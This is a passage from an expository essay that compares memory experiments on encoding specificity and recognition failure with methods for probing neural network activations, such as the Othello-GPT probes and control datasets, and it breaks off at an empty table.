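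Students with blank lines tended to miss whole categories. Once they recalled one word from a category, they recalled as many of its words as the students who had the category names, an average of 2.32 across the lists with more than one word per category. Even with the names, students missed about a quarter of the words on the list with 48 categories. This doesn't show that those words were gone, and Tulving and Pearlstone thought that more powerful cues might recover still more.

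All the students then took a second test with the category names. Those who had the names on the first test recalled 21.20 words on average, against 21.17 before, so trying again with the same cues made almost no difference. Those who had started with blank lines improved on nearly every list but still recalled fewer words than the other group.

### Words that people recall but don't recognise

Failing to recognise a word does not show that it is unavailable, because people sometimes fail a recognition test and later recall the same word. This happens even though the test supplies the word and the person only has to say whether it was on the list. Sixteen people in Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968) learned 48 pairs of words until they had been through the list twice without a mistake. They then failed to recognise about 10 percent of the second words in the pairs.

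Tulving and Thomson produced a much larger effect in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973). Their first experiment had four stages.

1. Students studied words beside weakly related cues, such as WATER beside "whisky".
2. They saw strongly related words, such as "lake", and wrote down whatever these brought to mind, which was often a studied word such as WATER.
3. They looked through what they had written and marked any words they recognised from the list. They recognised only 24 percent of the studied words they had written.
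4. They got the original cues, such as "whisky", and recalled 63 percent of the studied words.

An experimenter who stopped after the third stage might have concluded that three-quarters of those words had left no trace. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only the words that students wrote down and the second covers the whole list. Some students may also have been cautious about marking words. Still, at the end students recalled many words that they had not marked a few minutes earlier.

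One explanation is that students who understood WATER as something to add to whisky did not connect it with the water of a lake. Research on famous people's surnames fits this explanation. Recognition failure was common for names that many people share, such as Cooper, but almost absent (1.4 percent) for names that bring only one person to mind, such as Kierkegaard.

Nilsson and Gardiner (1993), in *Identifying exceptions in a database of recognition failure studies*, collected all the published studies of this kind since 1973. Most of the results lie near a curve that Tulving and Sandra Wiseman had proposed in 1975:

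P(recognised | recalled) = P(recognised) + 0.5 × [P(recognised) − P(recognised)<sup>2</sup>]

If people recognise 60 percent of all the words, the formula predicts that they will recognise 72 percent of the words they can recall and fail to recognise the other 28 percent. If people could recognise every word they can recall, the figure would be 100 percent. The psychologist Douglas Hintzman argued that arithmetic constraints push results towards the formula's curve, but this would not explain away the recognition failures.

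People can also fail to recognise a word immediately after recalling it. In *Recallable but not recognizable* (Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021), students studied 24 single words and then saw 48 cues, half of them strongly related to studied words. They answered each cue with a word, from the list if possible, and marked it right away as old or new. They marked as new 22 percent of the studied words they produced, compared with 7 percent for students who had no cues. Students who did not have to mark their answers recalled about as many studied words, so ordinary cued-recall scores probably include words that people would not recognise.

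These unrecognised words are weaker evidence of a surviving trace than those of 1973. In the norms, people who had never seen the list produced the right word from its cue with an average probability of 0.58, so many of the unrecognised words may have been ordinary associations. Someone who has not studied the pair is much less likely to think of WATER when given "whisky".

### Cues that fit too many memories

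A cue can fail even when the person has stored its relation to the target, because the cue also fits other memories. In *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, Nairne (2002) accepts that a closer match between cue and trace usually goes with better recall, but argues that the match does not cause it. On this view, recall depends on how well the cue distinguishes the target from the other memories it might bring back.

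A simple rule makes the argument precise. If *s* is the match between the cue and a memory, then

P(target | cue) = *s*(cue, target) / Σ *s*(cue, candidate)

where the sum covers the target and all its rivals. The table applies the rule to a target with two rivals.

| Match to target | Match to each rival | Chance of recalling the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67 |
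| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.40 |

If *T* is the match to the target and *R* is the total match to the rivals, the rule becomes 1 / (1 + *R*/*T*), so recall depends only on the ratio of the two. Recall stays the same if both double, and falls if *T* doubles but *R* more than doubles.

When there are no other candidate memories, the rule gives a recall probability of 1, however weakly the memory matches the cue. But a person with a poor cue often recalls nothing. The rule describes only which memory is recalled, so it needs an extra term for the chance that none is.

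Poirier and colleagues tested the rule's most surprising implication, that adding a correct cue can make retrieval worse. In their first experiment, students learned four nonsense words, each with three shapes. Two of the shapes were unique to that word, and the third was shared with one of the other words. At the test, students saw one or two shapes and picked the right word as quickly as they could. With one unique shape, they took 1.59 seconds on average. Adding the shared shape brought the test closer to what they had studied, but they took 1.91 seconds. With two unique shapes they took 1.62 seconds, so the delay did not come merely from seeing two shapes.

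Three further experiments used furniture in rooms, animals' favourite fruit, and adjectives that described people. In all three, adding a shared cue slowed participants by about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. In the animal experiment, the slower combination was the complete set of cues that participants had studied.

Poirier and colleagues trained people thoroughly so that differences in speed would reflect retrieval rather than poor learning. As a result, adding a shared cue made people slower but not less accurate. The ratio rule, however, is about the probability of recall. The experiment with rooms came closer to testing that rule. When people saw one piece of furniture unique to a room, they chose the right room 98 percent of the time. When they saw two shared pieces, which identified the room only in combination, they were right 84 percent of the time and took over a second longer.

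Lu and Goh (2009), in *Testing the Myth of the Encoding-Retrieval Match*, measured recall directly. Forty students studied lists of ten pairs such as ABORT-DONKEY. At the test they got either "abort" alone or "abort" together with "a four-footed animal". When DONKEY was the only animal on the list, the extra cue raised recall from 24 to 37 percent. When all ten targets were animals, recall was 28 percent with or without the extra cue. The cue no longer helped, as Nairne would expect, but it did not lower recall.

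Their second experiment shows that the match still matters when different cues have similar numbers of rivals. A cue that students had studied with the target worked better than a strongly related cue they had not studied, both on lists without rivals (41 against 35 percent) and on lists with many (24 against 16 percent). But each condition used different words, which could account for part of the advantage.

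These results make a single failure harder to interpret. The same trace can pass or fail a probe depending on what else the person has stored, so an experimenter needs to know how many other memories the cue fits before attributing the failure to the trace.

### Describing a trace by testing it with several cues

If one cue gives only a partial view of a trace, several cues should give a fuller one. In *Structure of Memory Traces* (1975), Tulving and Michael Watkins proposed describing a trace by the pattern of cues that recover it. An experimenter gives one group of people a cue for each word, then a different cue for the words they didn't recall. A second group gets the cues in the opposite order.

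Suppose two groups study the same 100 words and are then cued with rhymes and related words. The first group gets the rhymes first and recalls 50 words, then gets the related words and recalls 15 of the remaining 50. The second group gets the related words first and recalls 45. Related words can therefore recover 45 words, including 15 that rhymes cannot, so the other 30 must be recoverable with either cue. We can check this by giving the second group the rhymes next. If they recall 20 of the remaining 55 words, the overlap is 50 − 20, which is again 30.

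| | Related word works | Related word fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme works | 30 | 20 |
| Rhyme fails | 15 | 35 |

The data don't show that the last 35 words were forgotten, since a third cue might recover some of them. Experimenters using this method describe which cues can retrieve a trace instead of asking whether the trace exists, and they can extend the description by testing more cues.

The subtraction assumes that a failed cue leaves the trace unchanged. McLeod, Williams and Broadbent cast doubt on this in 1971, when they found that a cue worked better if another cue had already failed for the same word. *When retrieval cueing fails* (Watkins and Tulving, 1978) reports three experiments in which this benefit appeared only when people saw the earlier cue again alongside the new one. A second cue on its own was less effective than the first, perhaps because the first had already brought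 back the easier words. Watkins and Tulving concluded that they had no evidence that a failed cue changes the trace. This is itself a null result, but it is more convincing than most because the experiments also suggest an explanation for the earlier finding. Two cues together can narrow down the candidates more than either can alone.

Probing a network avoids this problem because researchers can save its activations and train any number of probes on them, in any order, without changing them. But because training another probe takes so little effort, researchers may be tempted to keep trying until one works.

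### Othello-GPT and the wrong question

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on sequences of moves. It learned to predict legal next moves without receiving a picture of the board. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

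Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got fewer than 2 percent wrong at the best layer. These larger probes still got about a quarter wrong on an untrained network, so their accuracy on the trained one did not come just from computing the board from activations that preserved the moves. The network seemed to keep track of the board, but in a form that a linear probe could not read.

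In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg went back to linear probes but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than by whether it was black or white. Their probes got more than 99 percent of the squares right in the later layers.

The network predicts moves for both players, and both follow the same rules, so it can use one procedure for both if it tracks which discs belong to the player about to move. The relation between the two sets of labels explains why the earlier linear probes failed.

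| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Theirs | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Theirs | Black |

The colour depends on a combination of the other two columns, in the same way that parity depends on a combination of two bits. Even if a linear probe can read the player to move and the owner of each disc separately, it can't compute the colour from them. A probe with a hidden layer can. (The linear probes for colour probably got as many squares right as they did because they could still tell which squares were empty.)

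Li and colleagues correctly found that linear probes could not recover colour. This did not show that linear probes could not recover the state of the board, because colour is only one way of describing it. A probe's designer chooses the labels, and the network may represent the same facts differently.

### Another probe, or another excuse

In this case, trying a new probe after a failure led to a discovery. But the same practice can also keep a hypothesis from ever being rejected. A researcher who is sure that a layer encodes sarcasm can move from linear probes to larger ones, then to other layers, then to other definitions of sarcasm, and stop at the first success. A defender of encoding specificity does much the same by deciding, whenever an unstudied cue works, that the student must have thought of it during study.

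Luck alone will often reward such a search. If each of 20 probes has a 5 percent chance of beating the baseline by accident, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64

Probes that share activations are not independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5 percent.

More data would reduce the role of luck, but a failed probe may still not count as evidence that a layer doesn't encode a property. Pimentel and colleagues argue that, as long as a network keeps its inputs distinct, some sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything the input determines. We would then know before running any experiment that the layer encodes every such property in some form. In the terms of memory research, everything the input determines is available, and experiments can only show what is accessible to which probes.

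The new Othello probes were no more powerful than the ones that had failed. Nanda and colleagues changed only what the probes had to predict, from colour to ownership, so the higher accuracy could not come from a probe that did more computation. The hypothesis that the network tracks ownership also explains why linear probes failed on colour and nonlinear ones succeeded, and it leads to a further prediction, which merely enlarging the probe would not. If the hypothesis is right, a linear probe for colour trained only on positions with black to move should do well on such positions and get the colours backwards when white is to move.

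When finding a probe requires a search, the control should get the same search. A researcher who tries ten probes on the real labels can try the same ten on shuffled labels, repeat the shuffling many times, and compare the best real score with the distribution of best scores from each shuffle. It also helps to search for information the activations can't contain. In a left-to-right language model, the activations at the third word cannot depend on the seventh, so a probe on them can't identify the seventh word any better than the first three words allow. If the search finds a probe that does, the data or the procedure has a leak.

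### What makes a null result informative

A failed probe can be worth reporting if readers can tell what the failure rules out, so the report should name the family of probes, the layers, and the exact labels. Others can check the claim that "no linear probe that we trained on this layer predicted tense correctly more than 52 percent of the time," whereas "the layer does not encode tense" is too broad a conclusion for any probe to support.

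Even within a named family of probes, a failure can mean that training did not find the best one. Apart from sampling error, a probe's score gives only a lower limit on usable information, as it does on mutual information, and a bad probe's limit may be far too low. A researcher who concludes that there is little usable information therefore needs some reason to believe that the trained probe is close to the best. This is easier with logistic regression, the usual linear probe, because standard methods can get as close as we like to its best fit on the training data. A probe with hidden layers belongs to a family that includes more possibilities, but its failure is harder to interpret because training can get stuck on a poor solution.

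A probe can fail because there is too little data. If it has too few training examples, it may not learn a pattern that is there. A researcher can check this by training on increasing amounts of data. If accuracy is still rising at the end, more data might change the result. A probe that has learned a real pattern may also look no better than chance if there are too few test examples. Suppose that a probe's true accuracy is 55 percent on a task where guessing gives 50. With 100 test examples, it would pass a one-sided significance test at the 5 percent level only about a quarter of the time, compared with about 94 percent of the time with 1,000. A report of a null result should therefore state the smallest effect that the study had a good chance of detecting.

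A positive control tests the whole procedure on a case where the researcher knows that the property is present. The simplest version uses the same kind of probe, with the same amount of data, to look for something that the activations are known to carry, such as the identity of the current word. If this probe fails too, the procedure is probably at fault.

An easy positive control proves little, however, because a probe that can identify the current word may still miss a rare or faint property. The control should resemble the property of interest in how many labels it has, how common each label is, and how strongly the activations vary with it. One way to do this is to add an artificial signal of known size to the activations and weaken it until the probe no longer detects it. The size at which detection fails is the detection limit, and the researcher can report that the probe would probably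 have detected any larger linear signal.

A positive control would not have prevented a mistake about Othello-GPT. Linear probes could have passed one by distinguishing empty squares from occupied ones and still failed on colour. Passing the control shows that the probe, the data and the code can detect a signal of that kind, but not that the researcher has chosen labels that match how the network represents the information.

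Finally, the researcher should decide, before seeing any results, how many attempts to make. A written plan might allow linear probes and probes with one hidden layer of 100 units, on every fourth layer, with two ways of labelling the property and a significance threshold adjusted for the number of combinations. If they all fail, the researcher reports that the prediction failed. Researchers can still try a different probe later, as Nanda and colleagues did. But anyone who designs a probe after seeing the failures should test it on data not used to design it, and should report the earlier attempts.

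## Setting the encoding conditions in human memory experiments

The main way to avoid circular reasoning is to control what people study, predict which cue will work, and only then test their recall. In 1968 Tulving and Osler did this with lists of 24 words. People studied each word alone, with one weakly related word, or with two. At the test, they got zero, one, or two weakly related words as cues for each word. Fowler reports that a weak cue helped only if people had also seen it during study. Replacing it at the test with a different weak cue lowered recall, and two cues worked no better than one.

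These results could not distinguish encoding specificity from associative continuity, which the psychologists Fox, Blick and Bilodeau had proposed in 1964. Associative continuity is the hypothesis that a strong old association is enough to make a cue work. It gives no reason to expect much from a weak cue that people first see at the test, so that cue's failure isn't evidence against it. The two hypotheses make different predictions about strong cues, which Thomson and Tulving added in 1970.

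### "Train", "white" and BLACK

Thomson and Tulving took their words from published norms, which record the first word people give in response to another word. Each target had a strong cue and a weak one. On average, 42 percent of people in the norms gave the target in response to its strong cue, and 1 percent gave it in response to its weak cue. The two cues for each target were chosen to seem unrelated to each other, in Thomson and Tulving's judgment, so that a student who studied "train" beside BLACK would have no particular reason to think of "white".

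The first experiment had 180 students in 12 groups of 15. Each group studied 24 words in one of three ways and took one of four tests. In the fourth test, which matters less here, students also had to recall the cue words. Students saw each word for three seconds and did not know what kind of test to expect, so groups that studied in the same way should have stored much the same information. The table gives the average number of words they recalled.

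| What students studied | No cues at test | Weak cues at test | Strong cues at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLACK alone | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| "train" with BLACK | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| "white" with BLACK | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

Weak cues added 5.0 words to recall for students who had studied with them, but the other students recalled 3.0 fewer words with weak cues than without.

Cue strength cannot explain this difference. "Train" has the same weak association with BLACK in the norms, regardless of which row of the table a student is in. If strength alone determined how well a cue works, weak cues would have added about the same number of words in every row. Better learning in some groups cannot explain the difference either, because each gain compares two groups that studied in the same way.

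However, a supporter of associative continuity could reply that studying "train" with BLACK for three seconds created a new association between them, while the old associations kept working. The decisive test therefore comes from the students who studied "train" with BLACK and then got "white" as a cue.

### When strong cues still helped

If the strict principle is right, "white" should not have helped these students, and they should have recalled about 10.7 words, as they did without cues. They recalled 13.9, a statistically reliable difference.

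Thomson and Tulving set too high a target when they took associative continuity to predict 19.0 words. That was the score with strong cues for students who had studied the words alone, and students who had studied pairs recalled fewer words even without cues (10.7). Strong cues added 4.9 words for students who had studied the words alone, and adding 4.9 to 10.7 gives a target of 15.6. When given strong cues, the students who had studied pairs scored closer to 15.6 than to 10.7.

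Thomson and Tulving then risked reasoning in a circle again by guessing that some students had ignored the weak cues, or that all of them had ignored the cues for some of the words. If so, students would have studied those words as if they had seen them alone, and strong cues would have helped students recall them.

We can check this guess roughly against the other scores. Suppose students ignored the weak cue for a fraction *p* of the words, and strong cues helped only with those. The gain from strong cues would be 4.9*p*. It was 3.2, so

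*p* = 3.2 / 4.9 = 0.65

Students would have had to ignore the weak cue for about 16 of the 24 words. Yet weak cues worked well for people who had studied in this way. If students recalled the ignored words at the rate for words studied alone, those words would account for 0.65 × 11.1, or about 7.2, of the 15.7 words they recalled with weak cues. The other 8.5 would have to come from the eight or so words whose cues they had not ignored, so they would have needed to recall all of them. With only 15 students in a group, this calculation doesn't refute the suggestion, but it does show that inattention would have to have been very common.

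### Two stricter experiments

In their second experiment, Thomson and Tulving tried to make students pay attention to the weak cues. Three groups studied two lists of pairs like "train" and BLACK and were tested with the same weak cues after each one. They recalled 18.3 words on average and had reason to expect weak cues again. On a later list, the test changed without warning. One group got no cues and recalled 7.1 words. The other two groups got strong cues, one on the third list and the other on the fourth, and recalled 5.5 and 5.4 words. These scores did not differ significantly from 7.1, so the strong cues gave no detectable help.

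Three other groups began with words alone and recalled 11.0 on average. When two of these groups unexpectedly got strong cues, they recalled 16.3 and 16.8. So surprise alone did not make strong cues useless.

Even so, students used to weak cues might have kept trying to answer with weakly related words, or the change might have confused them more. To test this, the third experiment had twenty-four students study lists in which half the words had weak cues and half had strong ones. On the last list, half of the cues of each kind changed at the test, and the answer sheet marked which cues were old and which were new. Students recalled 73 percent of the words when they saw the weak cue they had studied, and 33 percent when a new strong cue replaced it.

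Changing the cue reduced recall from 73 to 33 percent, which is consistent with associative continuity if study had created a new link between "train" and BLACK. To show that the strong cues gave no help, Thomson and Tulving needed a score without cues, which the third experiment did not include. Instead they pointed out that 33 percent of 24 words is 8, about as many as students had recalled without cues in the earlier experiments, but those students had studied different kinds of list.

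Another result makes that comparison look doubtful. When students studied words with their strong cues and then got the weak ones, they recalled only 3 percent (five students recalled one word each). In both cases a new cue replaced a studied one, so the strict principle doesn't explain why strong cues did so much better than weak ones. If recall falls to 3 percent with a useless cue, then 33 percent with strong cues suggests that those cues helped.

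Thomson and Tulving could not explain why recall was only 3 percent, when students in the same situation in their first experiment had recalled 9.2 words, or 38 percent. Thomson and Tulving conceded that associative continuity explained the asymmetry somewhat better, and claimed only that the evidence on balance favored encoding specificity.

### Checking what people encoded

The second experiment was a fair way to repair the explanation, because Thomson and Tulving turned their excuse into a prediction that could have failed. They predicted that strong cues would stop helping once students attended to the weak ones. Some evidence besides the scores with strong cues also suggests that attention did change. Recall with the studied cues was higher than in the first experiment (18.3 words against 15.7), and recall without cues was lower (7.1 against 10.7). We would expect both changes if students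 were tying each word more closely to its partner, although the experiments did not use all the same lists.

The first experiment's result still counts against the strict principle, because nobody showed that those students had ignored the weak cues. Using the second experiment's success to explain away that result would be an ad hoc defense of the principle.

As a manipulation check, the experimenters had students report what came to mind. Analysing those reports word by word could have decided between the strict principle and associative continuity. The strict principle predicts that strong cues will help only with words for which the student reported thinking of the strong cue or something close to it, whereas associative continuity predicts that they will help about as much with the other words.

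This check has two weaknesses. Reporting associations may change what people store, so half of the students should study silently to show whether their recall differs. People may also think of "white" without reporting it, so a little help with words for which they didn't report it wouldn't disprove the strict principle. Equal help with both kinds of words would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

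In *Context, integration, and retrieval*, Baker and Santa (1977) used another check, the order in which students wrote down the words they recalled. Some students had formed mental images that joined the words of a list in groups of four, and others had studied the same words however they liked. Without cues, the students with images recalled 17.5 words and the others 11.8. Students with images also kept the groups together more often, and if they recalled one word of a group they were more likely to recall all four. This showed that the images had tied the words together, without using the scores of the students who got cues. Strong cues raised recall to 19.4 for the students without images, but made almost no difference to those with them (17.7).

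Researchers can also check the materials. After their 1973 experiment, Tulving and Thomson noticed that students who had produced a studied word from a new cue recognised some words, such as QUEEN, more than half the time and others, such as COLD, never. The explanation that students understood COLD in a different sense during study is circular if the only evidence for it is that they failed to recognise the word.

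*Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes a test of this explanation. The experimenters first sorted the word pairs by meaning: "milkmaid" is similar to WOMAN, and "groom" contrasts with it. Students studied WOMAN with one of these cues, then produced it from a new cue that was either similar ("female") or contrasting ("man"). Twenty people who did not take the memory test rated how alike the senses of WOMAN were in the two pairs. They gave higher ratings when both cues were similar in meaning to WOMAN or both contrasted with it. The experimenters therefore predicted that students would recognise the word more often in those two cases.

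| Cue during study | New cue | Predicted recognition | Actual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | High | 46% |
| Contrasting | Contrasting | High | 53% |
| Contrasting | Similar | Low | 32% |
| Similar | Contrasting | Low | 46% |

One of the four predictions clearly failed. To explain the failure, the experimenters had to consider a second influence, such as similar pairs giving people more to think about during study. They could not have discovered this if they had inferred the sense of each word from whether students recognised it. The ratings concern only the materials, though, so they cannot show what any particular student was thinking.

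### The dispute of the 1970s

The psychologists John Santa and Linda Lamwers published the best-known criticism in 1974. They objected, according to Baker and Santa, that the results seemed to depend on how well students understood the task, since new cues were useless with some instructions and quite useful with others. They also objected that the principle was untestable, because nobody can know precisely what a person encodes during study.

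Baker and Santa tested the objection about instructions with a procedure close to Thomson and Tulving's second experiment. Students studied three lists of 24 weakly related pairs. After the first two lists, they got the weak cues. After the third, some got no cues and recalled 5.55 words. The experimenters gave the others strong cues and told them that the cues were new, that some were related to the studied words, and that they should think of associates for each cue and write down any studied word that came to mind. These students recalled 11.65 words.

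The sheet also contained 12 decoy cues unrelated to any studied word. Students wrote wrong answers for only about 5 percent of them, so they were not writing down whatever they thought of. They probably produced candidates from the cues and recognised the right ones, as generate-and-recognise theories describe. That would contradict the strict principle.

Baker and Santa also tried to answer the objection that the students had thought of "white" during study after all. In another experiment, students learned 16 nouns over four trials and then recalled about 90 percent of them with strong cues they had not studied. Twelve new people went through the same study phase but, instead of taking the recall test, saw the nouns again and wrote the first four associates that came to mind for each. The strong cue was among the four for only 34 to 43 percent of the nouns. The cues therefore seem to have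 worked for many nouns that do not readily bring those cues to mind. The associates were written after study and by different people, so they are only indirect evidence of what anyone thought of while studying.

Other experimenters also found that strong cues helped. In 1975 Leo Postman varied the strength of the cues at both study and test. He gave cues for only half of the words, to keep people from concentrating on associations. People recalled more when the cue stayed the same, as Tulving would expect, but strong cues at the test worked substantially better than weak ones, whichever cues people had studied. In a similar test later, strong cues helped pupils at a London school even though they had studied the words with weak ones.

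Tulving and his colleagues answered such findings in several ways. Thomson and Tulving had already discussed work by Bahrick in which new cues helped. They pointed out that Bahrick's weak and strong cues for a word were often related to each other, such as "child" and "boy", so that studying one could prepare a person for the other. This is a legitimate reply because anyone can inspect the word lists without knowing the recall scores. They also noted that Bahrick had told people to guess. To answer Santa and Lamwers, Tulving and Sandra Wiseman ran a test of what they called the confusion theory. Santa and Lamwers responded in 1976 with comments entitled *Where does the confusion lie?*

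Tulving also changed the principle. In a 1983 passage quoted in *Encoding specificity revisited*, he wrote that people recollect an event if and only if the properties of its trace are "sufficiently similar" to those of the information available at retrieval. This version allows a strong cue to work even if students never thought of it during study, as long as it resembles something they stored. But unless an experimenter has a way to measure similarity and decides in advance how much is sufficient, any cue that works will count as similar enough.

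In the same year, an experiment used words with two distinct meanings. People studied "iron", for example, either among metals or among utensils. The name of the category they had studied helped them recall the word, but with the name of the other category they did worse than with no cue. This supports Tulving's claim that a strongly related cue can be useless. The experimenters didn't have to infer the difference in encoding from recall, since any dictionary lists the two meanings. They suggested that earlier attempts had failed because they had not made people encode the words distinctively enough. That is the same guess Thomson and Tulving had made in 1970, and it needs the same kind of check.

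### Words that people find but don't write down

A student who gets "white" and writes nothing may not have thought of BLACK, may have thought of it without recognising it, or may have half recognised it and decided not to risk a mistake. The ordinary score is the same in all three cases.

In 2002 the psychologist Philip Higham tried to separate these possibilities in an experiment modelled on Thomson and Tulving's. People could leave a cue unanswered under free-report instructions, but had to answer every cue under forced report, so the forced-report score included words they would otherwise have held back. Whether the cue matched what people had studied made no difference to their forced-report scores. Higham concluded that changing the cue had affected how well people judged their own answers and how willing they were to give them, but not whether the words came to mind.

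Zeelenberg (2005), in *Encoding specificity manipulations do affect retrieval from memory*, objected that Thomson and Tulving's 1970 design is confounded. Comparing a weak cue that people studied with a strong cue that they did not study changes both the strength of the cue and whether it was studied. With Thomson and Tulving's materials, someone who had never seen the list would get about 42 percent of the words right by giving the first associate of each strong cue, but about 1 percent by doing so with the weak cues. Equal scores under forced report could therefore hide a large benefit from having studied the weak cue. Zeelenberg ran three experiments designed to avoid this problem, and in them the match between study and test did affect forced-report scores.

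Higham and Tam (2005), in *Generation failure*, found that people have trouble bringing the target words to mind. When the experimenters gave some guidance about how strongly each cue and its target were related, people produced many more of the targets from strong cues and got better at recognising them. Letting people write several answers for each cue, without guidance, did not solve the problem. The guidance helped even when a list mixed different kinds of pair, as in Thomson and Tulving's third experiment, so mixing the pairs may not have removed the difficulty as intended.

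The likely reason is that people search for the wrong kind of word. After a list of pairs like "train" and BLACK, they may respond to "white" by looking for a word that is just as weakly related to it, and pass over the obvious answer. In later experiments, people who had studied such a list sometimes produced fewer targets from strong cues than people who had studied nothing and simply said what the cues brought to mind. Failing to store a link between "white" and BLACK during study cannot explain this, because the people who studied nothing had not stored one either.

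Strong cues therefore failed in 1970 at least partly because of how students searched and what they chose to write down. Zeelenberg's experiments still support the looser claim that a matching cue makes words easier to retrieve.

### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, people study items in one of two ways, *A* or *B*, and get one of two kinds of cue. Cue *a* fits *A*, and cue *b* fits *B*. If fit matters enough, *a* will work better after *A*, and *b* will work better after *B*.

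This reversal is strong evidence because it excludes several simpler explanations together. Suppose fit plays no part, and the score depends only on how good the study method is in general (α) and how good the cue is in general (β):

score = *f*(α<sub>study</sub> + β<sub>cue</sub>)

Here *f* can be any function that rises as its input rises, which allows for tests too easy or too hard to register every difference equally. If *a* works better than *b* after *A*, then β<sub>a</sub> must be greater than β<sub>b</sub>, so *a* must work at least as well as *b* after *B* too, and a reversal is impossible. A researcher who tested both cues only after *A* could not rule out that *a* is simply the stronger or more guessable cue.

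The same reasoning applies to the two study methods. If *A* gives better scores than *B* with cue *a*, and *B* gives better scores than *A* with cue *b*, neither can simply be the better way to learn. In a full crossover, the better cue changes with the study method, and the better study method changes with the cue.

Thomson and Tulving's first experiment produced a full crossover. After study with weak cues, weak cues gave better recall than strong ones (15.7 against 13.9). After study with strong cues, strong cues were far better (20.2 against 9.2). Each kind of cue also worked better for the students who had studied with it. Yet strong cues also helped people who had not studied with them. A crossover compares cues with each other, so it can show that a fitting cue works better. To show that a cue works only if it fits, an experimenter must also compare the unfitting cue with no cue.

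Morris, Bransford and Franks (1977) combined each of two ways of studying words with each of two kinds of test. For some words, people decided whether the word made sense in a sentence, and for others, whether it rhymed with another word. People then took either an ordinary recognition test or a test in which they had to pick out new words that rhymed with the studied ones. The scores are for words where the correct answer during study was "yes".

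| Question during study | Ordinary test | Rhyming test |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fit the sentence? | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Does it rhyme? | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Many psychologists at the time held that thinking about a word's meaning leaves a better memory than thinking about its sound. Thinking about meaning did lead to better scores on the ordinary test, but people did better on the rhyming test if they had thought about sound. Morris and colleagues explained this with transfer-appropriate processing, the idea that a way of studying is good to the extent that it exercises the processing the test will require. The results rule out the explanation that one way of studying is better for every purpose. They don't rule out a general difference between the tests, since people found the rhyming test harder whichever way they had studied.

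McDaniel, Kowitz and Dunay (1989), in *Altering memory through recall*, found the complementary pattern, a reversal between cues. Students who did not expect a memory test rated how well a word such as LARK belonged in a category with "jay", or how well it rhymed with another word. A day later they got a new cue, either another member of the category or another rhyme. To choose the cues, the experimenters had first asked other students to produce words from a large pool of possible cues, then picked category members and rhymes from which the targets were about equally easy to guess. The table shows the results for the 16 students who had no other test in between.

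| Rating during study | Category cue | Rhyme cue |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 27% | 23% |
| Rhyme | 8% | 14% |

Each kind of cue worked better for words that students had studied in the corresponding way, so neither cue was simply stronger. But with either cue, students recalled more of the words they had rated for category, so better learning in general also played a part. The differences between cues are small for a group of this size. Across all 56 students, most of whom had taken an extra test on the first day, students recalled 22 percent of the words when the cue matched how they had studied them and 15 percent when it didn't, a reliable difference. McDaniel and colleagues note that both effects parallel those Fisher and Craik found in 1977, when they tested recall soon after study.

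In both experiments, the researchers used the questions people answered during study to decide which test or cue was appropriate. This protects transfer-appropriate processing from the objection that it is circular.

Even a full crossover doesn't show how study produces its effect. The students who thought about rhymes may have stored more about how the words sounded. They may also have learned to search for words by sound, as students who studied weakly related pairs seem to have learned to search for remote associates. An experimenter could test the search explanation by having everyone study some words each way in a mixed order, and stating beside each cue which kind of relation to use. McDaniel and colleagues did both, and cues that matched how a word was studied still worked better.

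## Changing training or planting known content in neural networks

A researcher has much more control over a neural network than over a student in a memory experiment. An experimenter can put "train" beside BLACK but can't make the student attend to it. A network learns only from the examples it gets, and the researcher can even change its activations directly. The researcher can therefore predict, before fitting any probe, which networks should encode a property.

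| What the researcher sets | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A property is easier to decode from a network whose training examples made it useful than from one whose examples made it useless | The probe does equally well on both |
| Training objective | If two networks learn from the same text for different purposes, a property that serves only one purpose is easier to decode from that network | The probe does equally well on both, or better on the other |
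| Amount of training | A property that the network has to learn becomes easier to decode as training goes on | The probe does as well before training as after it |
| Planted content | A readout recovers the content, but not from a similar network that lacks it | The readout misses the content, or reports it for both networks |

When researchers plant content in a network, they already know what a readout should find. If a separate test has confirmed that the content is there, a failed prediction counts against the readout. When researchers change the training instead, a failed prediction counts against an explanation of why the network carries a property. For example, Zhang and Bowman trained networks of the same design on similar text, some to predict words and others to translate. Probes found more grammatical information in the networks trained to predict words, but they could have found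 no difference.

### Networks that had no use for tense

In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Tense could help, for instance if a sentence about the past rarely follows from one about the present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made tense useless for this task by keeping only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a standard dataset. They trained networks on these pairs and, for comparison, trained networks of the same design on an equally large sample of unfiltered pairs. They repeated the procedure with singular subjects and with singular objects.

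Belinkov calls the filtered collections control datasets. A control dataset changes what the network itself learns from. It is easy to confuse with a control task, which gives the probe arbitrary labels and leaves the network unchanged.

The networks turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units predicted the tense from that list. The probe's own examples included both tenses, and the verbs in its test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so it could not succeed by memorising verbs. The table gives its accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50. "Pretrained" and "random" describe the network's word vectors at the start of its training.

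| How the network combines words | Pretrained, mixed tenses | Pretrained, past only | Random, mixed tenses | Random, past only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
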